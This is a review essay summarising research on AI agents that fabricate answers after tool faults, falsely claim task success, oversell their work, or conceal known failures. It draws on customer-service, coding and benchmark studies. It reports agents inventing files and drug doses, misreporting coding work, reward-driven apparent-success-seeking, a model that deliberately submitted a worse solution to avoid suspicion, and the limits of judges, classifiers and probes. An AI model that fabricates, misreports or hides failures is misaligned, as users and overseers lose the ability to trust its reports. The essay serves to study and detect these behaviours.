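Agents fabricated much more often after some types of fault than others. When the tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. The true effect is probably larger, because this figure includes 84 runs in which there was no data to cut, so the fault changed nothing. When the system denied permission, agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%. Fault type explained only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, but that was more than the choice of model explained (3.8%).

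Because those faults differ in more than their content, the researchers ran another experiment that kept the task and the faulted call the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty but valid result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message, while the smallest model's rate hardly changed, from 37% to 33%. So the content of the response affects how often agents make up answers, but a weak model may do so even after a clear message that the data is unavailable.

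In 554 of the 609 runs where the tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call no more than once. The records therefore don't support the idea that agents fabricate after many failed attempts, when they are running out of steps. Repeating the call wouldn't have produced the right data, because these faults would have recurred every time, but the low number of repeats suggests that the agents didn't suspect anything.

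Kaynar and colleagues also report that agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7% when they retried it once or not at all. Much of this difference may come from the type of fault, so it doesn't establish that retrying reduces fabrication. A call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so a run with that fault usually ends up in the low-retry group.

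Another test added a monitor, made up of a stronger model and code that compared the final answer with the tool outputs. The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the data was partial.

### Whether reasoning or a warning helps

The two studies' findings on reasoning seem to conflict. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart on the same tasks and faults, and the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often. The gap was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude, and 4.0 for DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek gap could be chance. Kaynar and colleagues normally had their agents write out some reasoning before each action. When they removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% under partial data.

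Differences in study design could explain this. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without written reasoning. Kraishan compared different models and told all of them to work step by step, so even the ordinary ones could write some reasoning. Kraishan's comparison is therefore closer to a lot of reasoning against a little than to some against none. It may well be that commenting briefly on a result helps, but training a model for long deliberation adds nothing more. Kraishan's sibling models also differ in their training, so deliberation may not have caused the gap.

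The studies also measured different things. Kraishan counted whether the agent wrote about a problem right after the faulted call. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing, which could lower reasoning models' scores if they left their doubts unstated. Kaynar and colleagues counted false final answers. These measures can differ because an agent can miss the fault at first and correct itself later, or notice it and still give a false answer.

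Both studies found that reasoning made no clear difference to how often agents succeeded. In Kraishan's pairs, the reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than the non-reasoning models, but reached the right end state about as often. In the other study, 45.6% of answers were correct with written reasoning and 45.5% without it. When agents didn't reason in writing, fabrications replaced some honest failures, which fell from 37.1% to about 29%. On this evidence, written reasoning helps an agent admit that it has no answer.

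The older calculator experiment also had mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy at judging outputs from 92% to 96%, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 79% to 70%. Most of the errors made with step-by-step reasoning were false alarms, in which the model copied the problem incorrectly and then rejected a correct result.

Adding instructions to the prompt has also had mixed results. Sun and colleagues added a short warning that the tool can give incorrect answers. With step-by-step reasoning, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 46% to 81%. Kraishan added a line telling two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. This made no measurable difference; the models noticed 60.6% of silent failures without the line and 59.6% with it.

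Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission, but it rose from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. When Li removed the instruction to perform every action exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a quick check could resolve. Most of the increase came from the weaker models.

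A plausible explanation is that an instruction helps when the agent can already see that something is wrong. A denied permission or a timeout is a visible sign, and the instruction affects how the agent responds. Truncated data gives no such sign. The calculator result fits this explanation less well, since the wrong number came without an error. But in that experiment the model had only one result to doubt and could do the calculation itself. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check may become less effective when the agent also has a plan to follow. That null result comes from one prompt and one model family, so a more specific instruction might do better.

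### Silent failures outside experiments

The experimenters in these studies introduced the faults themselves, so their results can't show whether such failures occur in practice. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for them in ToolUniverse, an existing collection of tools that connects AI agents to scientific databases and programs. An AI coding agent compared the documentation of 63 tools with their code to find suspected gaps, and the researchers ran test questions for each one. Two of the researchers checked the results for 15 tools by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases.

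Here, a silent failure is a call that seems to work but returns incomplete or unclear information without warning the agent. Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the databases' interfaces for other programs and 25 in the wrappers, the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. Missing data was the most common problem.

AMPSphere, for example, is a database of antimicrobial peptides, small protein fragments that can kill microbes. Its website shows how likely each peptide is to kill microbes and to damage red blood cells, but its API leaves out both figures, so an agent that looks up a peptide gets a valid record without them. ClinVar collects reports on human genetic variants. The wrapper drops the field that shows which reports count towards a variant's overall classification, so the agent can't tell which ones do.

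Some mistakes were the agent's own. ChIP-Atlas, a database about how proteins bind to DNA, provides a score for statistical significance, and its documentation explains the formula. The agent received the correct score but described it as a general measure of confidence.

The researchers wrote each test to target a suspected fault, so they warn against treating the 91 cases, or 46%, as the typical rate of silent failure in calls to scientific tools. The failures also concern information the agent looked up, not actions it took. Still, nobody injected them, and an agent using these tools would encounter them even if it did nothing wrong. Singh and colleagues observed that their agent generally mentioned loud failures, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that a result might be cut short.

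*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a published account of failures in one deployed agent system. In one incident, the system had stored a web server's error page, and the agent mistook the page for the content it had requested and wrote a confident analysis based on it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

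## How often agents claim success that did not happen

An agent that misses a silent failure may well report that the task is done. To find out how often agents do this, Advani collected 9,876 customer-service runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents completed the task in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

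### Customer-service agents

A program searched the closing message of each failed run for set phrases. It counted wording such as "successfully", "has been cancelled" or "all set" as a claim of success, and "I cannot", "transferred to a human" or "shall I proceed?" as an honest failure. It classified 616 of the failures (35.6%) as false successes and 753 (43.5%) as honest failures, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani labelled 200 of the false successes and honest failures by hand, and these labels matched the program's in 91.5% of cases.

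The labels are rough. The program uses the agent's wording and the final score, but doesn't check the specific action the agent mentions. If an agent changed a flight correctly but forgot the refund, "your flight has been changed" would count as a false success even though it is true. Ending with "shall I proceed?" is also not a clear admission of failure.

False successes made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks. Across all tasks, the share was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30 to 35% for the two Claude models, 40 to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a reasoning model. A model that rarely fails can have a high share and still make few false claims, so these figures don't rank the models by how often they mislead customers. The mix of tasks may also affect a model's share. Only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks were false successes, so a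 model that failed mostly in telecom would have a low share for that reason alone.

The telecom result may come from what the customer can do. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, so the agent can hardly close the case with "all set" if the customer has just checked and said the phone still doesn't work. If that is the explanation, independent checking prevents false claims very effectively.

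But Advani treats this as a hypothesis, with good reason. Telecom is the only one of the three domains where the customer can check, and it contains just 15 false successes. Telecom agents also do different work, troubleshooting devices rather than issuing refunds or changing reservations. The phrases the program looks for may fit claims about refunds better than claims about repaired connections. And if troubleshooting often ends with a transfer to a human, the program will record many honest failures whether or not the customer checked anything. To isolate the effect, someone would have to run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

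### Agents that use everyday apps

Advani repeated the analysis on published runs from AppWorld, where the labels don't depend on wording. When an agent finishes an AppWorld task, it can write "success" or "fail" to a database field, and separate tests check whether the apps ended in the right state. A false success is a run where the agent wrote "success" but the tests failed.

Agents falsely reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they wrote a status. This figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes declared failure. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are several generations old, so the percentage is poor evidence about current agents. It does show that false success is not just a product of Advani's phrase list.

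The share of failures that agents reported as successes was highest for the easiest tasks, at 88.2%, and fell to 76.0% and 70.1% at the two harder levels. Agents presumably fail more often on hard tasks, so a user could still receive more false claims there. The share also varied by app, from 65.2% for Amazon to 94.5% for Spotify. Advani suggests that failures are harder to hide when the task requires a concrete change, such as placing an order.

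### Why language-model judges did poorly

A company that runs such agents would like to catch false successes without inspecting every database. The obvious method is to have another language model read each run and estimate whether the agent completed the task. Advani scored these judges with a measure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple meaning:

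AUROC = P(the false success gets the higher suspicion score) + ½ P(the scores tie)

The judge scores one randomly chosen false success and one randomly chosen true success on how likely each is to have failed.

Of the five judges mentioned in the first section, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 0.640, where 0.5 is guessing. It got that score when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving it the full task specification left it at 0.632, so a lack of information about the goal doesn't explain the low scores. Telling judges to work through a checklist or go step by step didn't help much either. All five judges are old models, and newer ones may do better.

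Another comparison shows more clearly how the agent's wording influenced the judges. Advani had the judges score false successes alongside honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it had failed. Both kinds of run had failed, so a good judge would find them about equally suspicious and score close to 0.5. The judges actually scored between 0.18 and 0.30, because they consistently considered the honest failures more likely to have failed than the false successes.

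Advani also reports that judges did badly on the app tasks, where the best score was 0.54. This result is weaker than it looks because the sample contained false successes and honest failures but no true successes. A perfect judge would mark every run as failed and score 0.5. The test can't show whether judges recognise a completed app task.

### Simple classifiers and their limits

Advani then trained classifiers on labelled runs. The simplest one adds up weights for each word and pair of words to estimate whether a customer-service run is a false success. It scored 0.85 on tasks that were not in its training data. A classifier built from decision trees and a neural network with 184 million parameters both scored 0.83. The decision-tree classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a language-model judge.

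These classifiers probably do better because they learn from examples which patterns accompany failure, while the judges rely on their own impression of what success looks like. The classifiers seem to have learned more than the phrase list behind the labels, because the score hardly changed when Advani hid the 30 most important phrases, and a classifier that never saw the closing message did almost as well as one that saw only that message. Some of their performance comes from recognising tasks. The decision-tree version scored 0.94 in a random split, where the same task could appear in both training and test data.

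The paper's practical comparison is less fair to the judges. Advani reports that reviewing the 10% of runs that look most suspicious catches 72% of the false successes with the decision-tree classifier and 13% with the best judge. Yet 50% of the runs flagged by the classifier were false successes, compared with 58% of those flagged by the judge. These figures are consistent only if the two methods were tested on different mixtures of runs, with false successes making up about 7% of the classifier's runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. The classifier is still ahead on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mixture, but its advantage is smaller than the 72% and 13% figures suggest.

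The classifiers also transfer badly between domains. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored 0.66 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier's score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest failure messages in a confident style, and both classifiers and judges changed their verdict in roughly 20 to 25% of cases. Neither method checks the database. A classifier can help select runs for a person to review, but if it flagged 10% of runs, half of those flags would be false.

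### Claims about work that the agent didn't do

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test with five reviewing tasks, to measure overclaiming, in which an agent reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do. The tasks include auditing a billing service's code, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the tools work, and the files fit into the model's input at once, so the agent could read everything. The agent is also prompted to explain what its review covered.

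The researchers did 1,140 runs with twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.6. Most models did each task 20 times, but Gemini refused the three tasks that involved code. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent received at least one line found only in that file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

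In 409 of those 774 runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In another 213, it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, which gives the 80.4% figure. In the remaining 152 runs, the agent admitted that its review was incomplete. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Unlike the overall pattern, Grok-4.6 misled mostly by omission. It failed to mention the gap in 65.9% of its incomplete runs and made an explicit false claim in only 9.8%.

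The tasks also contained planted defects, which show what a user could miss by trusting a false claim. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The misses probably came from unread lines rather than from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, but only 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more defects (76.8%), but their users knew they couldn't rely on the review.

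Sharing the work with other agents didn't solve the problem. In 1,200 further runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but in 50.3% of the reviews that were still incomplete, the agent claimed the review was complete.

OverclaimBench measures claims about work done, such as which files an agent opened, rather than effects on the world. The agent's transcript already shows which files it opened, so it can pass without a state check by reporting that record accurately. The high overclaiming rates also depend on the choice of tasks. The researchers used large collections and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably lead agents to overclaim. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased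 the results against that model. They warn against applying their rates to agent work in general.

### Coding sessions in real use

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions, with no planted defects and no scenarios designed to provoke a certain behaviour. Some sessions came from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. The study looked for "overselling", in which the agent's messages would give a reasonable user a more favourable impression of the work than the evidence in the transcript supports.

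The definition covers cases of very different severity. In a mild one, the agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", though it could not access the page, which was behind a login screen. The claim was plausible because the agent had written the link into the code and deployed it, and the user could check it quickly. In a severe case, the agent was supposed to interview a user about a project, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent treated each one as a real choice, wrote a dozen decisions that the user had never made into a project file, and presented them as settled.

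Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In its own sessions, the rates were 5.7% and 0.1%, so the study's headline figure of around 2% severe cases applies only to the public data. The two groups may differ in their users, tasks and models, so the gap doesn't show that Transluce's agents were more honest. For the same reason, Transluce warns against comparing models. Overselling rates in the public data ranged from 17.4% for Opus 4.7 to 62.2% for Haiku 4.5, but with only 46 sessions for Opus and 37 for Haiku.

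The judge was a language model, Claude Opus 5. Advani's results are a reason for caution, but this judge had an easier task because it only had to compare the agent's claims with evidence in the transcript, not work out whether the world had changed. A second model then argued against each severe verdict, so the severe cases have had more scrutiny than the 34.7% figure. The rate of overselling also includes claims that the agent later corrected and claims about minor parts of the work.

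*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work. Typically it said that a feature worked or that a deployment had succeeded, and the developer replied that it hadn't. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding the request (26.95%) were more common. In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not.

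This method finds only the false claims that a developer noticed and complained about. A language model searched for the episodes and sorted them. Two experts checked 200 of the episodes it found and judged 93% of those genuine. In nearly half of the misreporting episodes, the record didn't show a cause.

Misreporting has become a larger share of all episodes over time, but agents may not be making more false claims. The number of episodes per developer message fell over the same period, so misreporting may have fallen more slowly than other problems. Part of the rise may also come from command-line agents, which run in a text terminal and became more common in the later months. They misreport in a larger share of their episodes than agents inside a code editor (26.66% against 20.36%). When Tang and colleagues analysed each type separately, the share rose for both, but neither rise was statistically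 significant.

The two studies of real use aren't independent, because both draw on *SWE-chat*. It supplied 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' sessions and more than half of Transluce's data.

### Why the percentages differ

The percentages differ widely partly because they have different denominators, such as failed runs, incomplete runs or all sessions. The table gives each published percentage and, where it can be estimated from the published numbers, the share of all runs or sessions.

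| Study | What counts | Published percentage | Share of all runs or sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail | Claim of success after a failed task | 45–48% of failed runs | About 10% |
| Advani, telecom | The same | 3% of failed runs | About 0.4% |
| Advani, app tasks | "Success" status after a failed task | 75.8% of failed runs with a status | Unknown |
| Smyth and colleagues | False or missing statement about unopened files | 80.4% of incomplete runs | 54.6% |
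| Transluce, public sessions | Overselling of any kind | 34.7% of sessions | 34.7% |
| Transluce, public sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions | 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreporting that a developer objected to | 22.58% of episodes | At most 18% |

The last estimate assumes that each of the about 3,640 misreporting episodes occurred in a different session. If some sessions had more than one, the share would be lower than estimated.

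The published 45 to 48% is the share of the airline and retail agents' failed runs in which they claimed success. How often a user can expect a false report is the share of all runs that end in one, which also depends on how often the agents fail. If they failed half as often but still claimed success in the same share of their failures, users would receive half as many false reports, but the published figure wouldn't change.

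A user who reads "your refund has been processed" needs to know what share of such claims are false. Advani doesn't report this share, but the counts allow a rough estimate. The airline and retail agents produced about 601 false claims of success and 4,538 real successes. If the agents reported success every time they succeeded, about 12% of their claims were false. The same calculation gives 0.4% for telecom. An agent's claims of success can therefore be fairly reliable even if it rarely admits its failures, as long as it seldom fails.

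The denominator explains only part of the gap. The 80.4% from Smyth and colleagues falls to 54.6% as a share of all runs, which is still far above Transluce's 1.8%. But the 1.8% counts only severe cases, and overselling of any kind occurred in 34.7% of the same sessions. Smyth and colleagues also set demanding review tasks, while Transluce looked at ordinary coding sessions. The studies checked agents' claims against different evidence, too. Advani used the final state of the environment, Smyth and colleagues and Transluce used the transcript, and Tang and colleagues used a developer's objection. If an agent saw a success message for a refund that never reached the database, Advani would count the false claim, but the two transcript-based studies would not. Tang and colleagues would find it only if a developer objected.

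### What the developers of the models report

Model developers also test for false claims and publish some results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours in its coding traffic.

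Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for deception about coding work and for behaviour when a search tool is broken. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception".

Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report by the technology site The New Stack about tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the report, the model's likelihood of concealing a failure in its coding work had doubled. Owen notes that the headline doesn't make clear what the model is compared with. Without a starting rate, a doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, a large difference for someone deciding whether to check the agent's work.

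Broader safety measures don't show how often agents falsely claim success. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as OpenAI's Sol model. That count covers all kinds of misaligned behaviour, so false claims could become more common while the total falls. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false. An agent that wrongly reports a finished task usually has no such instruction. Anthropic has already replaced Mythos 5.1 with the release it announced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

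## Why agents claim success: mistake, habit, reward or concealment

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes asking an agent to set up some new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent said only that the task was done. When Greenblatt later noticed that the machines weren't set up properly and asked about it, it turned out that the agent knew the script had failed.

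A false claim like this has at least four possible explanations. The agent may have made an honest mistake, such as taking the errors for harmless warnings. It may have a habit of ending tasks with "done", whatever happened. Training may have rewarded it for looking successful. Or it may have known about the failure and concealed it. More than one can be true, since a reward during training could produce the habit or teach the agent to conceal failures. The remedy depends on the explanation, because better evidence should help an agent that is mistaken but do little for one that ignores the evidence it has.

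### An honest mistake

If false claims are honest mistakes, the agent's reasoning should show no sign that it noticed a problem, and the claims should become rarer when the agent gets better evidence.

Many false claims by coding agents look like ordinary mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in their study overstated what the agent's work had achieved, and some of these relied on real but incomplete evidence. In one case, an agent had to give every table in a database the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent announced that all tasks were complete. But for tables that already had a certain kind of key, its code stopped before making sure the indexes were there. A human programmer could easily make the same mistake.

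*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that, judging by their reasoning, software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases. They still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests and error messages revealed what they had missed. Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. If such an agent falsely claims success, an unnoticed mistake is a less likely explanation. The 76% figure may be too high, since agents don't always mention what they notice.

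Honest mistakes are a poor explanation when the failure is plain from the agent's own record, as it was in Greenblatt's case. They also don't fit the household robots described earlier, which gave most of their false reports when they had made no progress.

### A habit of closing the task

A model may have learned that tasks end with a confident, complete-looking answer. If so, its claims of success will probably depend more on how it is told to finish the task than on whether its actions worked.

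An experiment in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* by Guo, Liu and colleagues supports this. They gave agents impossible tasks, such as answering a question from a file when the file-reading tool was broken. Many tasks also required a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice, which left little room to say "I couldn't open the file". When the researchers dropped the format requirement, the share of runs in which the agent didn't report the problem fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

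In a later test, Guo and colleagues gave agents a tool for reporting failure. Before that, the only dedicated way to finish was a tool called "final answer". With the new tool, the share of unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken. It fell much less when the file was readable but lacked the necessary information (from 90% to 67.5%), or when the agent had no tool for downloading a file (from 97.5% to 87.5%). Agents may also have taken the new tool as a sign that failure was an acceptable result, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of habit.

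Advani found that the customer-service model with the highest share of false successes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, used its reasoning to rationalise its claim that it had finished, rather than to check whether it had. One would expect this if the model tends to decide what to claim before it reasons.

But agents don't write "done" out of habit regardless of what they see. The agents Kaynar and colleagues tested, for instance, usually admitted failure when the system denied them permission. Habit also doesn't explain why some agents do extra work to make a failure look like a success.

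### A reward for looking successful

Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't always tell whether the agent succeeded, training can reward false claims of success.

Suppose an agent has failed. An honest report earns 0, and a false claim of success earns 1 if the grader believes it. The grader catches the false claim with probability d and then deducts a penalty k. On average, the false claim earns more than the honest report if

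(1 − d) × 1 − d × k > 0, which means k < (1 − d)/d

If the grader catches one false claim in five, d is 0.2, and the penalty must exceed 0.8/0.2 = 4 times what a success earns for honesty to score higher on average. If it catches only one in twenty, the penalty must exceed 19 times what a success earns. If a false claim that gets caught scores 0, just like an honest failure, lying scores higher on average whenever there is any chance it will go undetected.

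Training may strengthen whatever behavior scored well, even if the model never does this calculation or knows that a grader exists. This could produce the closing habit described above. If so, false claims should be most common on tasks that are hard to check. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that some agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended, science-style tasks that had no automatic check.

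Greenblatt describes a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, they tended to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check, then claimed to have finished. In one case, the agent had to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one operation while waiting for another. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It then called this an "additive approach".

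Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes mainly from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. He thinks the models were driven by motivated reasoning and a loose collection of drives and heuristics that did well in training, rather than by a deliberate plan. At one point he used software that let the agent stop only after it said it had gone through a whole checklist. The agent sometimes said this when it hadn't.

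These are one user's observations of models that Anthropic has since replaced. He used them for unusually hard, long tasks, and he says his explanations are partly guesswork.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader wants. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that required a certain tool, but first they had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

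The researchers did this with early and late versions from a single training run of OpenAI's o3. Copies of the late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader favored finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it favored honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap also grew between the early and late versions on a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to regulators.

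The late version's 87% was close to the model's rate before it had seen any of the documents. That would make sense if the model already acted as though the grader wanted the task finished. But this comparison is uncertain, because both sets of documents discuss honesty and may have made the models more honest in general.

This is good evidence that a model's honesty can come to depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. It is less direct evidence about false claims of success, because in the main test the model broke a promise in order to complete the task, whereas an agent that falsely claims success hasn't completed it. The result also comes from one training run of an old model, before any safety training.

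### Concealing a known failure

Guo and colleagues use the term "agentic upward deception" for an agent that hides its failure from the user, much as an employee might hide bad news from a manager. They define it as

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report, and τ is the full record of what it did. Φ takes either the report or the record and is 1 if it shows success and 0 if it shows failure. So the definition covers any run where the report shows success and the record shows failure.

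They tested eleven models on 200 tasks of five types. The table gives the average rates across models.

| Task | Problem | No mention of the problem | Other concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a file | The reading tool is broken | 62.5% | – |
| Answer from a file | The file lacks the information | 76.4% | – |
| Answer from a file | The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | – | Used the other file without saying so: 53.6% |
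| Download a file, then use it | There is no download tool | 72.1% | Made up the file: 22.3% |
| Download a file, then use it | The file doesn't exist | 60.7% | Made up the file: 45.0% |

The models differed widely. With the broken reading tool, GPT-4.1 failed to mention the problem in 27.5% of runs and Kimi-K2 in 97.5%. GPT-5 always mentioned the problem when the file didn't exist, but failed to mention it in 62.5% of runs with the broken tool. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

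The records often show that the agent had registered the failure. In one run, an agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In the worst cases, agents wrote a document such as a medical record, saved it under the name of the file they should have downloaded, and analysed it as if it were real.

The definition doesn't mention what the agent believed or intended, so an agent that honestly misread a test result would also satisfy it. Guo and colleagues accept that the behaviour can arise without any aim to deceive. For this reason, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) avoid the word "deception" in *MCAIR* and call the mismatch "completion unfaithfulness".

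Ignorance can't explain every false claim of success. When Guo and colleagues told agents not to guess and to report any problems, the rate of concealment fell from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi-K2, and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM-4.5. An agent that hadn't noticed a problem couldn't have reported it, unless the instruction also made it check more carefully. But an agent determined to hide its failures would presumably have kept hiding them despite the instruction. The result fits a habit or a learned preference for looking successful better than an intention to deceive.

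Pressure from the prompt may also cause false reports. The users in these tests put no pressure on the agents, but the software framework's standard prompt includes the line "Don't give up!" Xu and colleagues ran similar tasks with and without this line. Removing it lowered the rate of false reports from 80.9% to 73.6% for one small model and made no difference for another, so the line probably explains few of them.

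An earlier case shows how hard it is to infer intent, even when a model appears to be lying. In April 2025, Transluce investigated a pre-release version of o3 that claimed to have run code on a laptop, although it had no tool for running code. When users challenged it, it often invented more details to defend the claim. Transluce pointed out that o3 couldn't see its own reasoning from earlier turns, so it may have produced a plausible story when a user asked how it had found an answer. Another possible cause was training that rewards correct answers however the model reaches them.

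Written reasoning can be better evidence. Halstead and Westover asked the smaller o3-mini for the result of some code and insisted it carry out the algorithm exactly. They argue that reasoning models' written thoughts on such requests often reveal intentional deception, though they also propose other explanations. The same dispute came up when o3 deliberately did badly on some tests. *Why did my model do that* notes that people very often object that "the model is confused", even though o3 consistently recognised the strategy for getting away with it.

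In one of the clearest examples of concealment, a model hid a shortcut rather than a failure. As Højmark and colleagues recount, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is hard to explain as a mistake or a habit, since making the solution worse had no purpose except to avoid suspicion.

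### Whether the model holds the contrary information

An agent can conceal a failure only if it has information that the action failed. The simplest way to test for this is to ask the agent. When Greenblatt asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model's immediate answer was typically no. This shows that the model could detect the failure when asked, but not that it had already detected it when it claimed success. The question may have prompted it to reread the record, and may also have hinted that something was wrong.

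OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more systematic way to ask, by training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. According to figures in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a version of GPT-5 trained this way admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. But it also confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated, so a confession doesn't prove that the model knew about a mistake.

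Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether its final report would be false. They ran three small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks and on similar tasks with working tools. The probe combined activity from the first step, the last few steps and the moment before the model wrote its report.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.909 and 0.934. The best language-model judge for each model scored between 0.825 and 0.844, on average 0.086 lower than the probe. The judges were older models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the probe had the advantage of being trained on runs of the same kind.

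A detector could get much of this score without recognising false reports at all. The data contain 940 false reports, all from impossible tasks, and 2,270 faithful ones, made up of 1,431 real successes and 839 honest failures. Suppose a detector only recognised when a task was impossible. It would rank every false report above every real success but tie on the honest failures, and would score

1,431/2,270 + ½ × 839/2,270 ≈ 0.815

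The judges barely beat this, but the probe clearly did. If the test data had the same mixture, the probe must have scored at least 0.79 at distinguishing false reports from honest failures to reach its average of 0.922.

Even so, the probe doesn't show that the models knew they had failed, because it could predict honest mistakes as well as concealment. Suppose a model makes a false report whenever it overlooks the error message. Its internal activity would then lack a sign of failure that is present when the model reports the failure, and the probe could predict the false report from that absence.

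Xu and colleagues also used the probe to trigger a review. When the estimated risk of a false report passed 0.5, the software told the agent about the risk and asked it to check its claims against its record. The rate of false reports fell from about 57% to 16%, averaged across two of the models and three prompts. The paper gives this drop as "40.6%", but it is 40.6 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 71%.

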